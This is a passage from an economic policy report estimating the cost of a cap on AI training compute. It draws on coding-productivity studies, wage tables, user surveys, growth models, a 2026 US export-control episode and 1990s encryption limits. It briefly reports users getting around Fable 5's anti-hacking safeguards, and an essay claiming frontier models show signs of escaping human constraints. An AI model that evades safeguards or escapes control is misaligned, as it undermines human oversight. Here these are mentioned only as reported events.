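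Better models may still bring further gains. Agents already write tests, and a model good enough to be trusted with reviews would remove much of the delay. Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend on whether AI can produce code that needs less checking or take over more of the later stages. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress at Anthropic from speeding up further. Engineers there have strong models and want a lot of new code. But an AI laboratory is an unusual employer because it can use extra code to run more experiments immediately, while a bank's programmers may wait weeks for approval.

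This makes a ceiling more costly than the model's formula first suggests. Most companies already have more code than they can review, so the loss from a freeze would be small if better AI models only wrote code faster. The main loss would instead be progress at the later stages, including review, which is close to the skill of finding vulnerabilities.

### How much a new model adds

A freeze blocks future models, so the gain from one generation of models to the next matters more than the total gain from AI. There are three pieces of evidence on that generational gain, all rough.

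The best evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed programmers who started using Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release. The number of commits the tool added declined and then held steady while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to the better model rather than to practice, because early autocomplete users, whose tool ran on the same model throughout 2022, had no such rise. Changes to the Claude Code software could also have contributed.

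Among all Claude Code adopters, the effect on commits grew from 140% in weeks 11–20 to 199% in weeks 21–30, so they made about 25% more commits than ten weeks before. Over the whole period, a tripling of commits came with 29% more releases, a measure of finished work. At the same rate, the 25% increase would add roughly 5% to releases. This estimate is generous in crediting the whole rise to the new model, but it leaves out any help the model gave with review, and the extra releases may come later.

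METR's two trials suggest a larger improvement. Programmers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI, while the ten who returned for the second took 18% less time. That is a speed improvement of about 45% in well under a year. But the two confidence intervals overlap, the ten may have returned because they liked the tools, and the new recruits gained very little.

METR's survey respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. These figures imply that the multiplier grew 54% in the first year and would grow 25% in the second. Respondents who overrate the tools at every date could still be right about the trend, but the 2025 figures come from memory and the 2027 figures are guesses.

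Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4. If there are two such steps a year and each adds 5%, new models would raise finished software by about 10% a year. A range of 5% to 20% seems defensible. The low end assumes that people still do most of the review and new code piles up waiting for it, and the high end is a little below what the survey respondents expect for the coming year. Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that Cursor users sent 44% more messages to their agents after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out, mostly for harder tasks. Users evidently noticed the improvement, but message counts measure use, not output.

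### The gain from today's tools

Most of the evidence is consistent with the tools of 2025 increasing finished software per programmer by 5% to 30%, compared with using no AI. The top of the range is the combined effect on releases in the GitHub data, which is probably too high because it gives so much weight to occasional programmers. The bottom is close to METR's result for its new recruits and takes into account the small, uncertain effect in the company records.

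The company records end in March 2026, and none of these studies covers Mythos 5, Opus 5 or anything later. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Adding one year of progress at 5% to 20% gives an estimated output gain of roughly 10% to 55% from today's tools, with 30% as a reasonable middle figure. The upper end depends on agents having begun to take over testing and review, as their makers say they have. Otherwise, a team could not gain 55% even if AI wrote all its code instantly.

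These figures are averages for programmers who use the tools, and individuals will differ widely. Someone who builds small programs alone, with no colleagues to wait for and no old code to protect, may well be several times as productive as before. The figures also leave out people who could not program before and can now make software with an agent, because they have no earlier output from which to calculate a percentage increase.

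## Estimating the value lost under a ceiling

The cost of a ceiling is the difference in economic value between a future without the ceiling and a future with it, and at most one of them will happen. Economists can estimate this difference from programmers' wages, the sales and usefulness of AI products, or models of the whole economy. The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Starting from programmers' wages

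If an agent lets a programmer finish 25% more work, the employer gets work that would otherwise have cost another quarter of a salary. The value that a ceiling removes in one year is then roughly

yearly loss = W × s × (g₀ − g₁)

Here W is what employers pay for software work in a year, and s is the share of it that goes to people who use the tools. The gain g₀ is how much more those people produce without a ceiling than they would with no AI, and g₁ is their gain over no AI under the ceiling. A loss in a later year counts for less because money today can earn interest. The total over several years is the sum of the discounted losses, where the loss in year t is divided by (1 + r)^t and r is the discount rate (5% here).

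The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the official U.S. survey of employers, reports 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025 with an average wage of $148,100, or about $250 billion a year in total. Adding programmers, testers, and web developers and designers brings the group to 2,150,380 people earning $139,850 on average, or about $301 billion a year, rounded to $300 billion in the example. The full cost of American software work is higher because the survey leaves out the self-employed, some bonuses and employers' spending on benefits.

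The share s must match how researchers measured the gain. The gains in the previous section are for finished software per programmer who uses the tools, so s is the share of pay that goes to those programmers. The example assumes 80%, which is a guess, leaving $240 billion. If the gain were only in the speed of writing code, s would be only the share of the job that consists of writing code, which Dubach put at 25% to 35%.

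Suppose today's agents raise output by 25%, and without a ceiling the gain would reach 60% in three years. Output per programmer would then rise by 8.6% a year, a little less than the middle estimate of what new models add. Under a strict freeze, the gain stays at 25%. Under a leaky freeze, where training methods keep improving, the gain grows at 44% of the normal pace. A rollback leaves programmers with something like the autocomplete tools of 2022, which raised releases by 10%.

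| Path | Gain in years 1, 2 and 3 | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 | Loss in year 3 | Three years, discounted | Ten years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 36%, 47%, 60% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Leaky freeze | 30%, 34%, 39% | $14 billion | $31 billion | $50 billion | $86 billion | $145 billion |
| Strict freeze | 25%, 25%, 25% | $26 billion | $53 billion | $84 billion | $146 billion | $565 billion |
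| Rollback | 10%, 10%, 10% | $62 billion | $89 billion | $120 billion | $244 billion | $843 billion |

The ten-year column assumes that the gain without a ceiling stops rising at 60%. Under that assumption, the leaky freeze catches up in the seventh year and causes no further losses. It costs more than half as much as the strict freeze over three years, but only about a quarter as much over ten. If the gain kept rising past 60%, the leaky freeze would not catch up and every ten-year total would be too low. The totals also hold the wage bill constant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more jobs for developers and testers between 2025 and 2035, which is too little growth to change the totals much.

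Researchers have used the same formula to value the gains that AI has already brought. The early draft of *Who is using AI to code?* put American wages for programming tasks at $400 billion to $600 billion, counting programming done in almost 900 occupations, many of them not programming jobs. The revised version, published in *Science*, raises the wage estimate to between $637 billion and $1.06 trillion, according to The University Network's *AI Now Writes Nearly One-Third of New Code, Global Study Finds*. The published abstract gives a 3.6% rise in output, which makes the value $23 billion to $38 billion a year. The 3.6% already reflects how much people used AI, so also multiplying by 29%, the share of new code that AI wrote in that study, would count AI use twice.

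In the published results, experienced developers account for almost all of the gain and novices benefited very little, according to *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a summary by IT:U, the university of one of the study's authors. Experienced developers also earn more, so weighting the gain by wages would probably raise it somewhat above 3.6%.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how the strict freeze's loss in year 3, $84 billion in the example, changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

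| Changed assumption | Loss in year 3 |
|---|---|
| Count only software developers ($250 billion of wages) | $70 billion |
| Count programming in all occupations ($637 billion to $1.06 trillion) | $178 billion to $297 billion |
| Half of programmers use the tools, or all of them do | $53 billion, or $105 billion |
| New models add only 5% a year to output | $48 billion |
| New models add 20% a year | $218 billion |
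| Value the extra software at what it costs to make today | $67 billion |
| Companies want no extra software at all | $53 billion |

The estimate depends heavily on the pace of improvement and the definition of programming work. The discount rate has little effect over a few years. The three-year total of $146 billion would rise to $152 billion at a 3% discount rate and fall to $139 billion at 7%.

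The last two rows correct a flaw in the simple formula. The official wage bill already includes pay for people who use agents. If a given salary bought 100 units of work before AI, it buys 125 today and would buy 160 in three years without a ceiling. That is 28% more than today, or $67 billion on a wage bill of $240 billion. The simple formula uses 35% and gives $84 billion because it prices the extra software at what it would have cost before AI.

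Even $67 billion assumes that companies want all the extra software and value it as highly as what they already have. If they already have all the software they need, they gain only by paying for fewer hours of work. Today's output would take 125/160 of the hours, a saving of 22%, or about $53 billion. That saving is a gain to society as long as the programmers who are no longer needed find equally valuable work elsewhere. Real companies probably fall between these cases. The draft of *Who is using AI to code?* also does not allow for code losing value as AI makes it more plentiful, a limitation it acknowledges.

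### Starting from what sellers earn

The second method begins with the sellers' accounts:

yearly loss = lost revenue − cost of serving it + lost consumer surplus

For the 100 small firms from the start of the report, this gives a loss of $370,000 under the freeze. The first method gives the same answer, because the firms get work worth $400,000 less from the old agent than they would have from the better one, and the old agent costs $30,000 less to supply.

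Both methods measure the same loss, so adding their estimates would count it twice. A firm pays for a coding agent because the agent adds to its output, so the value of the added output already includes the seller's profit and the firm's surplus. The wage formula leaves out the extra cost of running better agents, which should be subtracted from the $84 billion.

Lost revenue can be estimated, at least roughly, but sales figures don't measure consumer surplus. One shortcut is to use the historical ratio of innovators' profits to the total benefit of new technology, which the economist William Nordhaus estimated. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his finding as innovators keeping only around 3% of the social return on the major advances of the late twentieth century. In the 100-firm example, the seller bears $20,000 of the $370,000 loss,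 or about 5%.

Nordhaus's 3% ratio is good evidence that buyers would bear most of the loss from a freeze, but dividing the sellers' lost profit by 3% is a poor way to estimate the total loss in a young industry whose profits change sign from one quarter to the next. Suppose a freeze costs the sellers of coding agents $20 billion a year in sales. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing, so the lost margin after computing would be around $10 billion and the total loss $333 billion. But Nordhaus was measuring profit beyond an ordinary return on investment, and Anthropic also has to pay for salaries and much else. Its operating profit that quarter was about 8% of revenue, which would make the lost profit $1.7 billion and the total loss $56 billion. In the next quarter Anthropic made an operating loss, so the same calculation would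 show the freeze as a benefit.

### Asking users what AI is worth to them

Surveys offer a more direct measure. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each of about 1,900 American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month for one of seven amounts, chosen at random, between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. For 115 million adult users over 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that updates the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026.

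Half of users said they would give up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers did not count any value above $500, which lowers the estimate. But the offers were hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated how much they value AI. Regular users value AI far more than occasional ones do, and so do people who use it for technical help such as coding.

Users pay far less than these values. Collis, who co-wrote the study, estimated that American users gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while its makers had about $7 billion in revenue there, so users got about 93% of the benefit. The sellers' share is larger than Nordhaus's 3%, but it is calculated before subtracting their costs.

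The survey's $172 billion estimate is for losing AI altogether, whereas a freeze would take away only future improvements. The rise from $116 billion to $172 billion gives some idea of what those improvements are worth. Nguyen separates growth in the number of users from growth in the value per user. Using the published figures, this method attributes about $31 billion of the increase to existing users valuing AI more, about $19 billion to new users, and another $5 billion to the two effects together. New users could still arrive under a freeze, so better models can account for at most about $37 billion of the $56 billion increase. Their contribution is probably smaller, since people also learn to make better use of the models they have.

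The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though AI companies released stronger models in those months. One small decline in a survey might be noise, but it fits the idea that a typical user, who mostly looks things up and drafts text, would hardly notice a freeze, while a professional programmer would.

Some of this surplus overlaps with the wage estimate, because 49% of respondents also use AI for work. A freelance programmer who finishes jobs sooner will include the extra income in their answer. An employee will probably count an easier working day but not the employer's extra output. Adding the $172 billion to the wage estimate would therefore count some gains twice, and using it instead would leave out most of what companies gain.

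### Starting from the whole economy

By Hulten's theorem, if an activity accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.2% more productive. The wage method is the same calculation for one occupation. American programmers' wages total $300 billion, about 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and the $84 billion loss is about 0.3% of that economy.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, applied the theorem to all the tasks that AI might take over. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, sets this out as a product of four numbers:

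productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labor's share of the cost × share of labor time saved

Acemoglu estimates that AI can do about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. Labor makes up about 53.5% of the cost of such tasks, and AI saves 27% of the labor. Multiplying these four figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66%, which Acemoglu treats as an upper limit over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. That gain would be worth about $200 billion a year at the end of the decade.

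Anthropic's estimate is about 30 times as large. The company had its model Claude estimate how long a person would need for the tasks in users' conversations. From the time saved, it calculated that widespread adoption of existing models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labor productivity for ten years, or nearly 20% in total. *AI Economics* attributes the whole gap to the time saved per task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments. AI Native Landscape gives Anthropic's average saving as about 80%, three times Acemoglu's 27%. But a threefold difference alone cannot produce a thirtyfold gap. Adoption must explain much of the rest, because Acemoglu expects companies to automate less than a quarter of the tasks that AI can do.

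Anthropic's figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. In January, Anthropic (2026) recalculated it to account for tasks on which Claude fails, which lowered it from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for companies that connect to the model directly. A separate adjustment accounts for bottlenecks within a job. For example, a teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes the tasks that AI does not speed up a serious constraint, this adjustment alone lowers the gain to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Both adjustments together leave 0.8 points for the app and 0.6 for direct connections. Even 0.6 points a year would make the economy about 6% more productive after a decade, which is about nine times Acemoglu's figure.

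Both numbers estimate the gain from adopting AI of a given ability. People could keep adopting it under a freeze, so neither number is the cost of a freeze. Anthropic based its calculation on models older than Claude Opus 4.5, all of which a freeze would leave in use. A freeze would forfeit the additional gain from models that succeed at more tasks and save more time on each, while a rollback would forfeit most of the gain, whichever estimate is right.

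Acemoglu also distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because the results can be checked objectively, from tasks that depend on judgment in context. Programming has more of the first kind than most work, since a computer can run the code and its tests. Productivity estimates for coding may therefore hold up better than those for management or teaching, although deciding what to build and reviewing other people's changes still require judgment.

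Economists disagree about how much AI will add to the economy. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Acemoglu as finding it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" and Brynjolfsson as expecting potentially massive ones. Recent national statistics give Brynjolfsson's view more support. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, had found no sign of AI in the aggregate figures, but changed that view in March 2026 after the government revised productivity upwards. However, the revision covers the whole economy, and many things other than AI could have caused it.

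### When AI speeds up research

Hulten's theorem values an improvement only as cheaper production of what the economy already makes. Growth models add the effect on research, which builds up over time because discoveries stay in use. Suppose research raises American productivity by 1% a year, and better AI makes research 20% more productive, raising the rate to 1.2%. The country spends roughly $1 trillion a year on research, so under Hulten's theorem the improvement is worth about $200 billion a year. In the growth model, the economy is about 2% larger after ten years than it would have been. At today's size that is $600 billion a year, and the difference keeps widening.

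The largest growth forecasts come from models in which AI can replace human labor almost everywhere, including in research. The economy can then expand its workforce by building more chips, and the larger workforce produces still more chips and better AI. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found it plausible that world economic growth would rise about tenfold, from around 3% a year to around 30%, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

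These growth models differ from Acemoglu's mainly in how many tasks AI can take over. Acemoglu estimates how much cheaper a limited list of tasks would get, while the growth models cover the case where AI can do nearly everything. Even a few remaining human or physical steps can slow the process a great deal. If a drug project spends 30% of its time waiting for patients to respond to treatment, doing everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. Discoveries may also become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Research on AI itself has fewer such obstacles because most of its experiments run on computers.

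Even a small chance of very fast growth would outweigh everything else in the estimate. If a freeze removed a 1% chance of growth running ten percentage points higher for a decade, the expected loss would be more than $400 billion a year by the end, five times the coding loss in year 3. This figure depends almost entirely on the 1%, which nobody knows how to estimate. It also includes only the benefits of faster growth, although the automation of AI research, which helps to produce the largest gains in these models, is also what MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent.

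### Uses other than programming

A limit on training compute applies to a general-purpose model, so translators, office workers, students and scientists would also go without the improvements. Coding is a large share of what people do with these models, but usually less than half. According to Anthropic, mostly coding-related tasks accounted for 34% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025, and 46% of the traffic from companies that connect to the model directly. Education was second in the app at 15%, and office and administrative work had grown to 13% of that company traffic.

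If a freeze hurt every use equally, dividing the coding loss by coding's share of use would give the total loss. The $84 billion coding loss in year 3 would imply a total of roughly $180 billion with the 46% share and $250 billion with the 34% share. Coding's share of economic value may differ from its share of use. AI Native Landscape reports that software developers accounted for 19% of the gain in Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate, which would put the total at about $440 billion, though the 19% figure is second-hand. All three totals are probably too high because coding ability has been improving faster than most other skills, so a freeze would cost a programmer more than a typical office worker.

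Medicine could be the exception. U.S. regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year and a ceiling delayed it by one year, the loss at that value would be $130 billion, more than the strict freeze costs programming in year 3. It is unclear how often a freeze would cause such a delay. Many of the specialized models that help design drugs or predict protein shapes take far less compute to train than a leading chatbot, so a ceiling at the frontier would not affect them. General-purpose models would matter more for reading the literature, planning experiments and writing analysis code. Neither the wage method nor the surveys capture this kind of loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out any change in the rate of scientific discovery.

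### A delay or a permanent loss

The ten-year totals assume the ceiling stays in place. If a government lifted it after three years, the loss would be much smaller, partly because chips would keep accumulating in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a laboratory that pauses research while its stock of computers continues to grow.

Suppose the laboratory's compute doubles every year, so that the research it can complete by year t is proportional to 2^t. If it pauses from the end of year 1 to the end of year 2 and learns nothing in that time, it loses 2² − 2¹ = 2 units of research. A result that it would have reached at the end of year 3 needs 2³ = 8 units, and now arrives when 2^t = 8 + 2 = 10, which is after 3.32 years. The one-year pause therefore delays that result by about four months. A result due at the end of year 5 arrives only about one month late,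 because the two lost units are small relative to the 32 it needs.

In the coding example, the strict freeze costs $146 billion over its first three years. If the government then lifted it and programmers recovered half the lost ground in the fourth year and the rest by the fifth, the total would be about $180 billion, compared with $565 billion for a ten-year freeze. The recovery would be slower if companies had stopped buying chips, as some probably would under a ceiling with no end date. Rapid catching up is also dangerous, since the laboratory passes through each new level of ability faster than it would have without the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

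### Share prices and idle data centers

News of a ceiling would probably cause a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, but the fall would be a poor measure of the policy's cost. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. Some of those profits would never have come, because investors can be too optimistic, and others would have come at the expense of rival firms. The second method already counts the part that is a real loss to the economy as the sellers' lost profit, so adding the fall in share prices would count it twice. The fall would also leave out the buyers' loss, which is larger.

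Shareholders' losses on data centers can also overstate the loss to society. Suppose a company has already spent $10 billion on a data center. Without a ceiling, the center would do work worth $14 billion over its life, after running costs, and customers would pay the owner $12 billion of that. Under a freeze, it runs existing models instead and does work worth $9 billion. Customers pay only $4 billion for that work because many other owners offer the same service. Shareholders lose $8 billion, but customers gain $3 billion because their share of the benefit rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, so society loses $5 billion.

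If the company had not yet built the center, the freeze would also save the $10 billion, and the chips, electricity and builders could go to other uses. The loss would then be $4 billion, the value the center would have created beyond its cost. Part of the capacity behind Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments does not exist yet, so a freeze would bring some similar savings. If Anthropic failed to pay for the rest, the default itself would only move the loss from one company to others.

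A financial crisis would add a real cost to the ceiling, on top of the value that programmers and other users would go without. If lenders had put so much into data centers that the write-offs forced them to stop lending to other businesses, companies with no connection to AI would cancel investments and lay off workers, and the economy would lose output. A government could reduce this cost by announcing the ceiling early, so that companies stopped signing new contracts before it took effect. But early notice would also give laboratories time to rush through one last large training run.

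## Whether governments would accept a ceiling

No government has capped training compute, so the best evidence on whether one would is a related case. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the U.S. Commerce Department put export controls on both models because of fears about hacking. Anthropic took them offline worldwide, and the department withdrew the controls on June 30.

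### Eighteen days in June

The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), reprinting Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore had to disable the models for everyone. It later said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

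Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but the government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking.

The legal basis was thin. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to a 2018 export-control act and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked, among other things, whether other models, including open-weight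 ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted.

Every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, stayed available during the shutdown, and so did competitors' models. Programmers therefore lost one generation of progress, about 11 points on SWE-bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured the effect of this loss by comparing the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. When the first group had access to Fable 5, their pull requests were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be merged within a week. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points less likely to 4.3 points more likely, so the true effect may be zero. These developers also didn't slow down during the shutdown, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before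 the release and 5.2 after access returned.

Merging is a crude measure, though. Developers were already getting more than 90% of their pull requests merged, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample that Hua checked, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. A programmer who finished the same work in half the time would look no different on this measure. Hua also studied six ordinary model upgrades and found that developers who switched to the new model got 2.4% more pull requests merged a week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That range includes both zero and the 5% gain per model that the GitHub records suggested earlier.

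Even at 5%, the national loss would have been small. Eighteen days without Fable 5 would have cost about $600 million if every American programmer who uses AI tools had already switched to it, but hardly anyone had switched so soon. After access returned, even the early adopters used it for only about 27% of their pull requests, down from 82% in the first three days. This drop doesn't show that they placed little value on Fable 5, because Anthropic had by then limited how much of it a subscription covered.

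Defenders were more upset than programmers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, arguing that it took the best tools away from the people who repair software. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and protects classified networks, also learned that they would lose Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using the Mythos models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired because of the order.

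The financial cost to Anthropic appears to have been slight. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch left its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue unchanged. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and expected most of that drop to reverse if the controls were lifted. Anthropic listed in November, but it still warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

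The department reversed itself in two steps, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on June 26 and withdrawing the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in return. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but that also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

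### Two readings of the shutdown

This episode offers supporters of a ceiling some encouragement. A government hostile to most regulation of AI took the strongest publicly available coding model off the market over cyber risk, within days and without a new law. It kept the restriction in place for more than two weeks despite complaints from a leading company, its allies and its own security agencies. It also kept some control afterwards. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter of that day as the start of a regime in which Washington controls the release of frontier models.

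Skeptics have the stronger argument on how long a ceiling would last, which matters most. The government backed down on its controls within 18 days, even though they cost little and the next-best model was still on sale. A freeze would also cost little at first, but its cost would grow every year. The controls also did not restrict training. Anthropic kept developing models throughout and released Opus 5 in July.

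The government may not have entirely given way, since it obtained a better filter and a look at future models. But officials chose to filter the model rather than keep it off the market, and the filter costs programmers much less. The department might have held out longer if the controls had contained the ability to find these flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including an open-weight Chinese model, could find the same flaws that had alarmed the government.

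The episode may also reflect the government's dispute with Anthropic more than its AI policy. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk, so the government may have been quicker to act against it. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is evidence against this explanation, though OpenAI agreed to that request and nobody threatened it with penalties.

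### Strong encryption in the 1990s

The United States once spent years trying to hold back a widely useful kind of software, encryption, for security reasons. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so from 1992 American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys at home and a 40-bit version abroad.

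The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, warned in 1996 that the limits could cost American firms $60 billion of revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated a loss to the American economy of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. A much more cautious 1996 study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, put the cost at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and gave no upper estimate.

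These figures differ widely because the industry estimates relied on forecasts of future sales, much as an estimate of a freeze's cost relies on assumptions about models that do not exist. The government relaxed the limits before anyone could check the forecasts. Still, the institute's range comes to between 0.1% and 0.2% of the American economy a year, and the strict freeze in the earlier wage example costs programming about 0.16% a year over its first three years. The government tolerated complaints about a loss of roughly that size for most of a decade.

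It could do so partly because American buyers lost little, since they could always get the strong version. The cost fell on exporters and on foreigners, who do not vote in American elections. A training ceiling would deny better models to domestic customers too.

Three pressures ended the policy. The 40-bit limit stayed fixed while computers got faster, so 40-bit encryption protected less and less. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed machines, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke one in three and a half hours. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption that American companies could not sell abroad. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Online shopping was growing too, and banks and retailers needed strong encryption at both ends of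 international transactions. Bills to end the controls gained wide support in Congress, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that parts of the controls violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

In 1998 the government allowed wider export of products with 56-bit keys. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review by officials. This closely resembles June 2026, when the government also dropped a limit on a product in exchange for an early look at it.

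A ceiling measured in FLOP would face the same first two pressures. Better training methods would make it outdated, as faster computers did to the limit on encryption keys, and developers in countries outside the agreement would fill the gap. The export rule was meant to let the US read its adversaries' communications, but it also made Americans less secure. In 2015, 15 years after the rule ended, researchers found that the weak keys were still in software and that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them.

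### What governments want now

The Trump administration has shown it will delay a model's release, but its officials have not proposed limiting training. The executive order the president signed on June 2 relies on voluntary cooperation between companies and the government before powerful models are released. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported in May that industry lobbying had stopped an earlier order, although much of the president's political base favors regulating AI.

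David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, opposes limits. He at first blamed Anthropic for the June shutdown, saying the company had refused to fix the problem. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned that restricting access to America's best models would undercut the president's strategy for staying ahead of China. He also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning getting the government to write rules that only large companies can easily meet. On November 30 he criticized a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it would burden small developers and help the richest laboratories. The threshold is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

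That objection has some force against rules that require paperwork. It is weaker against a hard ceiling at the frontier, which would stop only the companies rich enough to reach it and, if anything, give small developers time to catch up.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law. Of the bills before it, the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a ceiling, and Casar has said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), which will make it easier for the bill's sponsors to get hearings. Passing the bill would be much harder, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

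Many Republicans in Congress are worried that American companies depend too much on Chinese models. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting because they are cheap and work well. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and strengthening American open models. Members who share this worry are unlikely to vote for a ceiling on American models unless China accepts one too. If American companies are already switching to Chinese models to save money, they would have one more reason to switch once those models were also better, which would make a ceiling harder to enforce.

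China's government has moved towards regulating AI but has not proposed a ceiling. The Chinese news site ifeng reported on November 3 that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

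An essay in a party journal is not a negotiating position, but China also has an economic reason to consider a freeze. Its best open model was about three months behind the best public American ones in early December, and American chip controls make larger training runs harder for its laboratories. If both countries stopped at today's frontier, China would give up little that it could soon have reached alone, and its companies could catch up, so the United States would give up its lead. A freeze is therefore an easier concession for Beijing than for Washington, and American negotiators would probably ask for something in return.

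Britain and the European Union mostly want access to advanced models. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but testing does not limit what a company may train. The EU's AI Act lets developers train general-purpose models above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but gives them extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that after the June shutdown the EU pressed for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defense, and India used the episode to speed up work on its own models. Semafor found that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

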